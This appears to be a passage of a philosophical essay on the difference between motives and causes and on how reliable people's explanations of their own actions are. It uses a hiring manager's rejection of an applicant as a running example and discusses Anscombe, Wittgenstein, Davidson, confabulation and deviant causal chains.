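# Motives and causes: how motives are discovered, and whether asking an agent for its reasons is reliable

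## What is a motive, and what is a cause?

A motive is what someone acted for or out of, such as an aim, a past wrong, or a feeling like friendship. A cause of an action is anything that affected whether or how it happened, whether or not the person took account of it. People usually settle why someone acted by asking that person, but "Why did you do that?" can be a request for either a motive or a cause. How far they can rely on the answer depends partly on which they wanted to know.

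Suppose a manager rejects a job application. When a colleague asks why, he says the applicant lacked experience. He read her file late in a tiring day, and she was older than the other applicants. Her experience, the late hour and her age may all help explain his decision, but not necessarily in the same way.

If he is telling the truth, he acted on her lack of experience, which he considered and counted against her. The late hour may have made him tired enough to skim the second page of the file. If he would have invited her to an interview after reading the same file at nine in the morning, then the hour was a cause of the rejection, though he surely did not think "it's past six, so I'll turn her down". It might also have affected only how he rejected her, by making the letter curt. Her age could have influenced him in either way. Perhaps he thought that she would retire soon and held that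 against her, in which case he acted on it, whatever he tells his colleague. Or perhaps her date of birth affected how he read everything else, so that a gap in her record looked worse to him than the same gap in a younger person's, and he never noticed. In that case her age was a cause of the decision without being a consideration for him.

Whether he was right to reject her is a separate question. The answer depends on whether she did lack experience, whether the job needed it, and what else counted in her favor.

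### Motives, intentions and reasons

These differences are easy to miss because the word "why" covers all of them. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she spent much of the book trying to specify that sense. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes it from two others. Someone who says that the cafeteria has french fries today and is asked "Why?" may answer with evidence, such as a sign that said so. If the lights in a house go out, the answer gives a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture, the answer gives his reason, such as needing more coffee. The manager's colleague could get any of these kinds of answer. "I've seen the rejection letter" is evidence that he turned her down, "he was exhausted" offers a cause,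 and "she lacked experience" offers his reason.

An intention is what a person means to do or bring about. The manager who rejects the applicant might intend to keep the post for somebody who can do the work unaided, and it would be natural to call that his motive too. But Anscombe held that motive is the wider notion, because some motives are not aims for the future. A man who kills his brother's killer acts from revenge, which is a response to a past wrong. Someone who acts out of friendship has what she called a motive-in-general, or interpretative motive, because mentioning the friendship shows the action in a certain light. So if the manager had rejected the applicant because she once kept him from getting a promotion, he would have had a motive even if he hoped to gain nothing by it. Anscombe also held that a motive is not a cause. Other philosophers disagree, and the broad sense of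 "cause" given above is neutral on what it is for a motive to move someone.

Philosophers have a narrower term, "motivating reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines as a consideration in the light of which someone acts. The entry's main example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His jealousy is a motive but not a motivating reason, because he does not reason from it. When he deliberates, he thinks about what Desdemona has done and hardly at all about his own feelings. Goals and desires are not motivating reasons either, for the same reason. The fact that Othello *believes* her unfaithful explains the killing, but it is not what he thought called for it.

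Strictly speaking, then, "she lacked experience" is the manager's motivating reason, and his colleague infers the motive from it, presumably that he wanted someone competent. People rarely separate the two in ordinary talk, and this does little harm. The distinction matters when a reason fits several motives. A manager could cite a lack of experience whether he wanted a competent recruit or wanted to keep older people out.

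A justifying reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Philosophers more often call this a "normative reason". One fact can be both a justifying and a motivating reason. For example, a finance minister may have good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and this may also be her own reason for introducing it. But a corrupt minister could introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still be a justifying reason for the tax, but she would not have acted on it. Othello, by contrast, acts on a consideration that is false and so doesn't justify what he does. Some philosophers would call it only an apparent reason.

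If the manager missed a page and the applicant had plenty of experience, her supposed lack of it motivated the rejection but does not justify it. If she really did have too little experience but he rejected her for her age, her inexperience was a justifying reason that did not motivate him. Even a real justifying reason may be outweighed by other considerations, since an applicant can lack experience and still be the best person for the job.

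The tiring day doesn't justify anything either. "I was worn out and misread the file" is at best an excuse. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adopts the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses. Justifying an action means showing that it was right, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong and pleading something that reduces the blame, such as ignorance or a mistake.

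### How his answer can go wrong

The manager claims that the applicant had too little experience and that this is why he rejected her. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A colleague who checks the file and finds that she was inexperienced has confirmed the claim about her experience but has not yet tested the claim about the manager's reason.

The answer may be a lie. On Bernard Williams's widely accepted definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive the hearer about its content. (*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers argue that someone can lie without intending to deceive.) So the manager lies if he knows that he turned the applicant down for her age and says "experience" to keep his colleague from finding out.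 He lies even though her record was thin, because he gives it as the reason for his decision and believes that it was not. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, so a true answer can, oddly, be a lie. If the manager thinks her age decided the matter, but her inexperience actually did, he still lies when he says "experience".

The answer may also be an honest mistake. In the simpler case, he is wrong about the applicant. He overlooked a page, took her for a beginner and rejected her for that reason, so he explains his decision correctly but is mistaken about her experience. In the other case, he is wrong about the decision itself. He sincerely believes that her experience affected his decision, when in fact only the time of day or her age did.

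Mistakes of this second kind are often confabulations. To confabulate is to give a sincere but ungrounded explanation of one's own conduct without being aware that it is ungrounded. The term is also used clinically for people with damaged memories. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti 2017) describes one such patient, modelled on a real case, who correctly reports that he has four children but says he has been married for four months, when it has been about thirty years. Asked how both can be true, he explains that the children are adopted. They are not, but he does not mean to deceive anyone, and is filling a gap in his memory with something that fits what he still knows.

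Bortolotti argues that healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices, and one of her examples closely resembles the manager's case. A company director hires Tim over Arya and says that Tim was more confident and had more relevant work experience. In fact Arya presented herself just as well and had just as much experience, and the director chose Tim because of a bias she does not know she has. On Bortolotti's account, this is confabulation because the director is ignorant of some of the main causes of her decision and makes a claim about those causes without proper grounds. To maintain her explanation, she also adopts beliefs that the evidence does not support, such as that Arya has the weaker CV. Adopting such beliefs is common in confabulation but not essential to it. Psychologists have also looked for this pattern in experiments on everyday choices.

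A confabulator, unlike a liar, believes his own explanation. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from other honest errors, because the difference depends on where the explanation comes from. Bortolotti is right, as I think most recent accounts agree, to treat lack of grounds as more central to the definition than falsehood, because a confabulated explanation can be true. Suppose the manager has no idea what moved him and says "experience" because managers generally care about that sort of thing. If experience did decide it, he has told the truth, but only by luck.

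On Bortolotti's account, he does not say "I don't know" because people who confabulate are unaware that they do not know. She distinguishes several ways in which the relevant information can be out of reach. The manager may never have heard that a long day can affect how people judge a file. He may have learned at a training session that employers mark older applicants down, but be unable to accept that he does so himself because he thinks of himself as fair. Or he may know about such effects but dismiss them here because he finds it absurd that the time of day should decide who gets an interview.

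The manager may also have misunderstood the question. "Why did you reject her?" can sound like a demand to defend the decision, and a manager who hears it that way will give the best case for rejecting her. He is then stating what he takes to be a justifying reason and making no claim about what moved him. Bortolotti grants that some apparent confabulations may be misunderstandings of this sort. A questioner can reduce the risk by asking what he had in mind when he put the file aside, before asking whether he was right to do so.

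Finally, the answer may be true but incomplete, because people often act on more than one consideration. The encyclopedia's example is someone who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If the neighbour complains, this person will probably mention only the lack of time. The manager might have counted both the applicant's inexperience and her age against her, but mention only her inexperience because he can't admit to the other reason. His answer would be true but would mislead his colleague, perhaps deliberately.

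Leaving out the hour is different. He never weighed it, so an account of what he acted on can be complete without it. But if the colleague wants to know what made the difference, perhaps because she is deciding whether managers should read applications in the evening, the same answer omits the fact she needs.

### What it would take for asking to be reliable

Suppose the colleague wants to know whether experience decided the matter, meaning that the manager would have kept the applicant in the running if her file had shown more of it. The manager's answer, "experience", is evidence that it did only if managers are more likely to give that answer when experience was decisive than when it was not. The diagnostic value of the answer is how much more likely they are to give it. People now ask AI systems to explain themselves too, and the same question arises about their answers. *Quantifying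 Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tested language models on identical résumés under different names, and in one version of the test told them to explain their reasoning, in the hope of reducing bias.

Some invented figures show how this works. Imagine 200 rejections like this one, and suppose that experience decided half of them, so that before anyone asks, the probability that it decided any given case is 50%. Where experience did decide, managers say "experience" 90% of the time, which makes 90 cases out of 100. Where it did not, they say it 30% of the time, which makes 30 out of 100. The colleague therefore hears "experience" 120 times, and in 90 of those cases it is true. Her probability should rise from 50% to 75%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for a single case:

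(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

With the same managers, an answer that does not mention experience is even more informative. She gets such an answer in 10 of the cases where experience decided and in 70 of those where it did not, so her probability that experience decided drops to 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

If managers instead say "experience" in 90% of the cases where it decided the hire and also in 90% of those where it did not, they give that explanation 180 times and it is true in 90 of them. Hearing it leaves the probability that experience decided the hire at 50%, the same as before asking. This holds even if all 180 managers are sincere, so confabulation can make asking unreliable in a way that a check for honesty cannot fix. If managers put their explanations together from what usually matters in hiring, they will give the same explanation whether or not it mattered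 this time.

Explanations can also be right most of the time without having diagnostic value. Suppose that experience decides nine rejections in ten and that every manager cites it after every rejection. The managers are right in 90% of cases, but anyone who already knew how often experience decides such cases learns nothing from their explanations.

The value of an answer also depends on what the listener wants to learn from it. Suppose that managers mention tiredness in 5% of the cases where it tipped the decision and in 5% of those where it did not. Then the manager's silence about the long day does not change the probability that it tipped his decision, even if his remark about experience is good evidence that her experience counted.

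## Are motives a kind of cause?

The manager's motive, whatever it was, seems to have made him reject the applicant, so motives seem to be among the causes of what people do. Ludwig Wittgenstein began to dispute this in the 1930s, and by the early 1960s his followers had persuaded many English-speaking philosophers that a motive explains an action in some way other than by causing it. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, then persuaded most of the profession to return to the causal view. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, people now often consider the causal view obviously true.

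The dispute matters to anyone who asks an agent for his reasons. A sincere statement about a cause can be wrong, and other people can look for evidence against it. Several of Davidson's opponents thought that a sincere statement of one's own reason could not be wrong in that way.

### Wittgenstein on reasons and causes

Wittgenstein (1979), in *Lectures on Philosophy*, the notes of his 1932–33 Cambridge classes, compares giving a reason with going back over a calculation. Someone who says that 13 × 25 is 325 can justify the answer by showing the multiplication, and someone who fixes a date for a meeting can point to the diary in which he found a free day. Neither needs an experiment to find his reason. But if a man wonders why he is frightened and somebody names a cause, that is a hypothesis that only experiments can establish. One also cannot always give a reason for a reason. A manager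 wants a competent recruit because the work is difficult and he wants it done well, but he soon has no further reasons to offer. If a colleague keeps asking "why?", the manager may start to talk about his upbringing, which is a cause.

Wittgenstein took this further in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students soon afterwards. In the main passage, quoted by Queloz (2017) in *Two Orders of Things*, Wittgenstein says that we need a number of experiences in which the same conditions led to the same sort of action before we have good grounds for saying that an action had a certain cause. An agent can state his reason without them. So the manager would have to compare many of his evening decisions with his morning ones before he could say with any confidence that the late hour made him careless. He could say "she lacked experience" straight away, even if this was the first application he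 had ever read. Wittgenstein used "motive" and "reason" interchangeably here. He thought people come to imagine a motive as a cause that the agent sees "from the inside" because "why" asks for both motives and causes, and because people say that they know their motives.

Wittgenstein's best-known example comes from psychoanalysis. Freud held that a joke can conceal a wish, such as a wish to slander someone, and that analysis can show a person why he laughed even if he did not know. The patient's agreement is the sign that the analysis has succeeded. Wittgenstein objected that if the analyst were looking for a cause, the patient's agreement would prove nothing, just as his opinion would not settle what had given him a stomach-ache. He concluded that psychoanalysis discovers reasons, because its explanations become correct when the patient accepts them, and no result in physics becomes correct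 that way. On his account, the agent's agreement is an essential part of finding a reason, whereas people find causes by experiment.

Wittgenstein also granted that the patient was not conscious of this reason when he laughed. That concession weakens the example more than Wittgenstein seems to have noticed, because the patient's "yes" may be a recognition or may only show that the analyst is persuasive. One could test this by telling the patient the same joke about a person he likes and seeing whether he still laughs. Wittgenstein would say that this experiment concerns the cause of the laughter, not the reason for it. His position is consistent, but it means the patient can be right about little more than how the joke strikes him now.

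### Anscombe's mental causes and motives

Wittgenstein distinguishes motives from causes largely by how people know them, because agents know their own motives but everyone has to conjecture causes. Anscombe, who studied with him and agreed that motives are not causes, found that this difference alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Anscombe needed to say when her question "Why?" applies to something a person does. It does not apply if he didn't know he was doing it or if it was involuntary, but it does apply if he answers "for no particular reason". To explain "involuntary" without circularity, she used the idea of knowledge without observation. Speaks illustrates this with her example of a man who knows the position of his limbs without relying on any sign, such as a tingle in his bent knee. Someone falling asleep also knows without observation that his leg has jerked, but he doesn't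 know in this way what made it jerk. Someone who gets up because he heard a knock had to hear the knock, but he doesn't have to observe anything more to know that he is getting up because of it.

But people know some plain causes in this way too. If a man says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled", he is sure of it at once, yet being startled was not his reason for knocking it off, because he had no reason. Anscombe called this "mental causality". Similarly, someone who paces up and down because of martial music can say immediately that the music made him do it, though he isn't pacing to achieve anything. Anscombe thought mental causes were unimportant in themselves, but she wanted to distinguish them from motives because philosophers had so often described motives as causes. She also distinguished them from the objects of feelings. If a child is frightened of a dog because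 of a story he heard the night before, the dog is the object of his fear and the story is its cause.

Mental causes are fairly easy to tell from forward-looking motives, which are intentions such as keeping the post for someone competent. The music has already played when the man starts pacing, whereas the competent recruit may never turn up. Motives-in-general, such as friendship, are also easy to distinguish, because mentioning one does not pick out an event before the action. Backward-looking motives are harder to distinguish, because "because he killed my brother" and "because the band was playing" both mention something that had already happened and that led to the action.

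Anscombe answered that revenge differs from a mental cause because it involves ideas of good and harm. Suppose again that the applicant once kept the manager from getting a promotion. If he rejects her in revenge, he must think that she harmed him and that the rejection harms her. If he learned that she had spoken in his favor, he would have nothing to avenge. And if he believed that the job would make her miserable, he could hardly take revenge by rejecting her. The man who paces to the music need not have any such thoughts. The music makes him pace whether he thinks the march is splendid or vulgar, and whether he thinks the exercise is good or bad for him.

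The same past event can play either role. Perhaps the sight of her name put the manager in such a bad temper that he skimmed her file, with no thought of paying her back. In that case, the old injury helped cause the rejection but was not his motive. Anscombe admitted that some cases fall in between. Her example is "I put it down because he told me to", which could describe someone who considered an order and obeyed it or someone who reacted to it almost as he would to a shout.

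This is a good way to sort answers, and it usefully prompts the colleague to ask what the manager thought the applicant had done to him. But it doesn't establish Anscombe's stronger claim that a motive is not a cause. Someone who believes that motives are causes can agree that revenge involves seeing a past event as an injury, and add that seeing it that way caused the manager to act.

### Motives as dispositions

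Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, gave a different reason for denying that motives are causes. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he treated motives as dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. On his view, when we say that a man boasted out of vanity, we mean that boasting is the sort of thing he does when there is someone to impress, not that an earlier event inside him caused it.

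Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, defends the point with a man who responds to grave news with a silly joke. Someone who explains the joke by saying that he is flippant fits it into a pattern. The news prompted the joke, and his flippancy was not a second cause. It can look like one because people tend to confuse a disposition with whatever underlies it. When a fragile vase breaks, everyone knows that it was made of glass, and the glass is part of a causal explanation. Nobody knows what underlies flippancy or stinginess, so mentioning these traits does not even point to a cause.

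Other philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion from dispositions. John Hyman's *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) presents recent work on dispositions as a new solution to the dispute. Schroeder reports that Hyman argues in a later book that desires are dispositions and that dispositions can be causal factors, so explaining an action by a desire is giving a causal explanation.

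Schroeder replies that people sometimes act out of character. A stingy man may one day give a beggar £50 with a generous intention, although he has no generous disposition. Hyman suggests that a disposition might be fleeting. But citing a disposition is meant to show that an act belongs to a regular pattern, so a disposition that lasts two minutes explains little about a single generous act.

This objection is also a problem for Ryle. The manager may have taken revenge only once in his life. Ryle could answer that a vase also breaks only once and was still fragile beforehand. That is true, but people know about fragility from other vases, whereas their only evidence of the manager's motive is what he did and what he says about it. The dispositional account suits vanity and friendship much better than a single act of revenge.

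### Motives as interpretations

Friedrich Waismann, who worked closely with Wittgenstein in Vienna, thought that agents are often very unsure of their motives. He therefore rejected the idea that a motive is an inner state which the agent finds by introspection and which triggers the action. In his essay *Will and Motive*, which Heuer reconstructs in *Motives and Interpretations*, Waismann called a motive "a kind of meaning", so that to state a motive is to interpret the action, or make sense of it.

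The main example is Raskolnikov in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who has killed a pawnbroker and her half-sister and confesses to his friend Sonya. She suggests that he was hungry or wanted to help his mother, but he thinks it was not so simple. He says he wanted to be a Napoleon, then dismisses this as nonsense. He says he did it for the money, and when Sonya objects he agrees with her, though he insists he was speaking honestly. Next he says he wanted to take a risk purely for himself, and finally that the devil led him astray. Heuer explains that if his motive were an inner state open to introspection, one would expect him to be surer of what it was.

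Freud could explain the instability by saying that something in Raskolnikov resists the truth, but Waismann thought it was too common for that. He used himself as an example, giving eight motives for writing his essay, including that the question interested him, that philosophers had neglected it, that he enjoyed writing, and that he suffered from a weak will himself. He had been conscious of none of these when he began, but he said he was entitled to claim them because he knew from experience which motives he could ascribe to himself. Raskolnikov and Sonya similarly reject greed as his motive because he isn't that sort of person, even though greed would explain the murder well enough.

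Heuer sees two difficulties. First, if people learn about their character from the motives of their past actions, they cannot have relied on knowledge of their character to identify all those motives. Second, Waismann never decided whether there is a correct interpretation. He wrote of "errors" about one's own motives, which suggests that there is, but he also thought that people would go on revising their interpretations indefinitely.

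Waismann allowed that some answers are stable, but only for simple actions. Heuer says she turns out the light because she is tired and wants to sleep, and she has no doubts about it. But she thinks the instability can also affect reasons that an agent considered beforehand. Raskolnikov had thought about the money, and for him it counted in favor of the murder, yet he denies that he acted for it.

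Uncertainty of this kind is evidence against the idea that people can always discover their motives by introspection. Motives could still be causes, just as a patient's illness has a cause even if the doctor changes the diagnosis five times.

### Must a cause be logically distinct from its effect?

Davidson set out to defeat a more direct argument. A. I. Melden held in *Free Action* (1961) that a reason is logically connected with the action it is a reason for. On the view of causation that philosophers had inherited from David Hume, a cause must be logically independent of its effect, so a reason could not be a cause. Queloz quotes Davidson's summary of the reasoning: a reason explains an action by redescribing it. "He was taking revenge" is another description of the manager's rejecting the applicant. It doesn't mention an earlier event, so there seems to be nothing that could be the cause.

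Davidson replied that this argument confuses events with descriptions of them. In Schroeder's example, if someone fatally wounds a man, it follows logically that the man dies, yet the wounding still causes his death. The same event can be described as a stabbing with a penknife, and it does not follow from that description that anyone dies. Logical connections hold between descriptions, but one event causes another however they are described. Davidson thought that a belief together with a favorable attitude, or the onset of these, causes an action. In the manager's case, they might be the belief that the applicant lacked experience and the wish for a competent recruit. The pair can both make the rejection intelligible and cause it. Davidson also argued that only causation can distinguish the reason someone acted on from other reasons he merely had.

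His reply to Melden succeeds, and even Schroeder, who rejects the causal view, accepts it. But it works only where there are two things to describe, and the philosopher Bede Rundle argued that often there are not. If a man's neighbor at dinner asks for the salt and he passes it, philosophers may say that a desire to do as she asked caused him to pass it, but their only evidence for the desire is that he passed the salt intentionally. Schroeder compares this to saying that a fence fell in a storm because it was such that the storm would blow it down, which only repeats that the storm caused the fall. But if the man had spent the evening trying to please his neighbor because he hoped to borrow money from her, he would have been aware of that desire before she mentioned the salt, and Schroeder allows that it could be one of the causes.

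Waismann argued similarly about emotions. If someone kills out of hatred and we subtract everything that shows the hatred, including the killing, the earlier slanders and the bodily agitation, what remains may be only a "calm thought" that the victim is hateful, which could hardly drive anyone to murder. Waismann concluded that the actions are part of the emotion and so cannot be its effects. Heuer points out that Waismann's opponent could count the agitation as part of the hatred and leave out only the actions, and what remained could then cause a killing. Even if the earlier slanders were part of the hatred, it could still cause the later murder, just as a fire that includes the burning of the curtains can still spread to the roof.

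So the logical argument rules out some supposed causes but not motives in general. The manager's wish to get through the pile of applications may only be a description of his getting through them. But a resentment that his colleagues have heard about for years can be identified independently of the rejection, and could well have caused it.

In one sense, reasons are still not causes. In *Reasons and First-Person Authority*, Schroeder (2017) borrows Hyman's example of Roger, who believes that the Security Services are pursuing him. If Roger flees to Brazil, his reason is what he believes, that they are after him. If he goes to see his doctor, his reason is more likely that he has this belief, which he takes to be a symptom. Neither reason is an event that took place in his mind at a certain time.

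Causalists can concede this and say only that "he fled because they were after him" is true if the thought that they were after him caused him to flee. In *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, Queloz proposes a reconciliation along these lines, in which both sides agree that reasons are not causes but that explanations by reasons are causal.

### Immediate knowledge and first-person authority

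Wittgenstein's remarks in the *Blue Book* suggest another argument: the agent knows his motive with certainty but can only conjecture the causes of his action, so his motive is not one of those causes. Queloz observes that this has the form of an old fallacy. A woman may know for certain who her father is and have no idea who the masked man in front of her is, even though he is her father.

Hyman attacked the premise that people can only conjecture causes. He thought both sides had relied on Hume's idea of causation as a relation between events governed by laws, which makes it seem that one must observe a regularity before one can know a cause. But people sometimes know causes immediately and with certainty, as does Anscombe's man who knocks over the cup. Wittgenstein himself gave the example of someone who gives a start and, when asked why, says that he saw a light. If people can know causes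 this directly, then the manager's direct knowledge of his motive does not show that the motive isn't a cause.

Schroeder grants that Wittgenstein was wrong to say that one can only conjecture a cause. But he thinks Hyman has missed the main point, which is the agent's authority rather than how quickly or surely he knows. However certain the man is that the light made him jump, someone might have put electrodes in his brain that made him jump at that very moment. The light and the jump are separate events, and he could be mistaken about whether one produced the other. By contrast, if a man sincerely complains that something feels painful, no further fact about how it feels could prove him wrong. Schroeder thinks an agent's reason works in the same way, because it is by definition what he can honestly answer when asked why he is doing what he is doing. Such a sincere first-person statement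 is called an avowal, and the standing that lets people accept it without further evidence is called first-person authority.

To show that this is not mysterious, Schroeder describes Fanny Robin throwing snowballs in Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. Her first snowball hits a wall and her second hits a window, which makes clear what she was trying to do with the first. If someone had asked her after the first throw, she would have said that she wanted to hit the window and attract Sergeant Troy's attention. The second throw and the answer express the same intention, and neither requires her to examine her mind. Strictly, her authority covers only what she is doing now. People extend it to the recent past because her wants and beliefs have probably not changed, but after some months she may be wrong.

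Queloz defends first-person authority with Wittgenstein's example of an observer who always guesses correctly what someone is thinking. The thinker's truthful confirmation is what makes the guesses correct. Queloz infers that even perfect knowledge of the brain would not let anyone overrule an agent's sincere avowal. This does not quite follow, because if a device's readings had matched a thousand careful avowals, a mismatch with the next one would be some reason to doubt that avowal. Queloz himself allows that self-deception can defeat an avowal.

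Schroeder explains many apparent errors by distinguishing an agent's reason from the cause of what he did. Someone may say that *the* reason a man proposed that night was that he was drunk, but that is unlikely to have been *his* reason. A subject who opens an umbrella because a hypnotist told him to may sincerely say that he wanted to check its condition. Schroeder, following Wittgenstein, says that the subject is mistaken only about the cause. The reason he gives can still be the best justification he can think of, though opening the umbrella was not really his own intentional action.

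Schroeder discusses a man who tells someone off for being rude, and who would not have been so harsh if he had not also been jealous of him. Schroeder says that the rudeness was the man's reason and that the jealousy was a cause of his vehemence. But jealousy is a motive in the ordinary sense, as it was for Othello. So even if Schroeder is right, first-person authority covers the considerations people act on and need not extend to the feelings they act out of. It gives no reason to deny that those feelings are causes, and Schroeder himself treats jealousy as a cause here.

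Another problem with defining a reason as whatever the agent can sincerely offer is that the agent may single out as decisive something that played no causal role. Schroeder accepts this. If the manager sincerely says he rejected an older applicant for lack of experience, then that was his reason, even if he would have rejected her with ten more years of it. People may sometimes mean this by "his reason", but an employment tribunal that asks why he rejected her wants to know what caused his decision.

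### What asking can establish

On Schroeder's view, the colleague can do no better than ask the manager, provided that the decision is recent and he is sincere. His answer settles what his reason was. She also learns which considerations he thinks justify a rejection, and may learn a good deal about his character from them, but she does not find out whether more experience would have got the applicant an interview.

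If Anscombe is right, the manager can tell her about mental causes as well as motives, because he knows some of each without observation. But she may have to ask a follow-up question, because "I saw her name and remembered the promotion" could introduce either a confession of revenge or a complaint about his bad temper. She can find out which by asking what he thought he was doing to the applicant. Ryle would have her ask other people too. If a motive is a tendency, someone who has worked beside the manager for years may know his habits better than he does.

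According to Waismann, how far we can trust the manager's answer depends on how well he knows himself and how complicated the decision was. It would be sensible to ask him again in a month, since he may change his answer on reflection, even if the first one was honest. But Waismann gave no clear reason to think the later answer would be closer to the truth, or that there is a truth about the manager's motive.

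If Davidson or Hyman is right, the manager's explanation is partly a claim about what caused the rejection. He may know the cause directly, as the man who starts at a light does, but he can also be sincere and mistaken. The applicant can check what he says against how he treated other inexperienced applicants. Even if his explanation is true, it may not include everything that caused the decision.

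## What makes one reason among several the motive?

Suppose the manager had two reasons to reject the applicant, her lack of experience and her age, and had both in mind when he decided. He could have acted on either or both, and she would have received the same letter. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, argued that only causation can explain the difference between a reason someone acts on and a reason he merely has. Anyone who denies that motives are causes has to explain that difference in some other way.

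### Davidson's argument

The argument dates from Davidson's 1963 paper, which the book reprints. It starts from the claim that a reason explains an action only if it shows what the agent saw in the action. The agent must therefore have a favorable attitude towards actions of some kind and believe that his own action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the "primary reason". The attitude can be a lifelong value or a passing whim, and the agent need not endorse it. A man may long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. People usually state only the attitude or only the belief because their listeners can supply the other.

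A primary reason explains an action only under some description of it. If a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, he may also alert a prowler without knowing it. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wish for light explains only why he flipped the switch. Similarly, the manager turned down an applicant who was both inexperienced and older. His wish for an experienced recruit explains why he turned down an inexperienced applicant, but leaves open whether he also meant to turn down an older one.

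Someone can have a primary reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The manager may want an experienced recruit and believe that this applicant isn't one, yet reject her because of her date of birth. His wish and his belief about her experience make the rejection reasonable from his point of view, but they are not why he rejected her. A reason can therefore fit an action without explaining it, so we still need to know what "because" means in "he rejected her because she lacked experience".

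Melden thought that the circumstances could supply the missing connection between a reason and an action. His example was a driver who is approaching a turn, knows that he should signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. In those circumstances, raising his arm is signalling. Davidson replied that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but nothing in the story makes it the reason he raised it. He could have been waving to a friend. If we explain an action by fitting it into a pattern, we have to say how the pattern connects the reason and the action. Everybody understands the connection between cause and effect, and Davidson knew of no other suitable connection. He concluded that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

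This is an inference to the best explanation, and Davidson said it holds only "failing a satisfactory alternative". It also doesn't require knowing a predictive law. Someone who sees a rock break a window can be sure of the cause without being able to predict which blows break which windows. Similarly, the colleague can say that inexperience caused this rejection without holding that the manager always rejects inexperienced people. Davidson doubted that anyone could find precise laws for predicting actions from reasons, because what looks afterwards like *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time.

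### Reasons that cause an action in the wrong way

Davidson raised a difficulty for his own view in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His wish and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

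A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's own reasoning about how to reach his goal. That seems to deal with the pigs, since the gunman planned to kill with a bullet, but not with the climber, whose chain goes wrong between his thoughts and his hands. Davidson considered adding that the climber's belief and wish must first produce a further wish to let go. But one would then have to say how they produced it and how it loosened his grip. Davidson wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action.

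Others have kept trying, and *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* (Keil 2007) sorts many of their proposals by strategy. One strategy is to specify the mental cause more exactly, for example by requiring an intention instead of a wish. This excludes the climber, who never intended to let go. Schroeder answers with a variant of a case by Roderick Chisholm, in which a man has decided on a murder and is driving to commit it. His eagerness makes him drive carelessly, and he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his target. His intention caused the death, but he did not kill the man intentionally.

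Another strategy requires the mental cause to lead to the action immediately, with no attack of nerves in between. Schroeder objects with a case in which the person plainly does act intentionally. He imagines planning to buy a bicycle for his own enjoyment and then hearing a moving story about the local bicycle shop's money troubles. The story reminds him of his plan, and he goes in and buys one. He likes the idea of helping the shop, and that thought set off the purchase, but he would never have bought a bicycle for that reason. The immediate cause of an action can therefore be a reminder or a pretext rather than the motive.

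Some causalists would leave describing the right causal route to science, and Alvin Goldman thought a full account would need a great deal of neurophysiology. Schroeder objects that people have been telling each other their reasons for centuries without any neurophysiology, so the ordinary notion of a reason can't depend on it. That doesn't seem to follow, since people could also tell gold from brass long before they knew what made the difference. But until somebody describes the route, "caused in the right way" only restates the problem.

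McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* relies on Stephen Yablo's general constraint that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce it and nothing superfluous. If a bull charges at anything red, then a cape's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet. In the climber's case, the argument would be that any sufficiently horrible thought would have shaken his grip, so his particular wish and belief were more specific than the effect needed. This is ingenious, but if only the thought of dropping his companion could have unnerved him, the content of that thought was not superfluous, and he still didn't let go on purpose.

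Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from control, developing Harry Frankfurt's idea that an agent guides his movements when he acts. The climber's problem is indeed that he has lost control of his hands. But a man may be in full control while he buys a bicycle, and we would still have to ask which of his reasons guided him. According to its abstract, *Reasons and Action Explanation* finds a problem about guidance that threatens "any theory of action", causal or not, so it gives the causalist's opponents little support.

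None of these proposals defines acting for a reason without relying on that same notion, and Keil defends Davidson's pessimism. But Davidson did not give up the claim that reasons are causes, and he didn't need to. A man who has a heart attack at the sight of deep water dies because of the water, but he doesn't drown. It may be hard to say exactly how water must kill someone for the death to count as drowning, yet nobody drowns unless the water kills him. Likewise, deviant chains show that causing an action is not enough to make a reason the motive, but they don't show that a reason could be the motive without causing the action.

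Suppose yet another thin résumé so exasperated the manager's colleague that he swept the file off his desk, and it landed among the rejections. The applicant's inexperience would then have caused her rejection, but he would not have rejected her for it.

### Motives without causes

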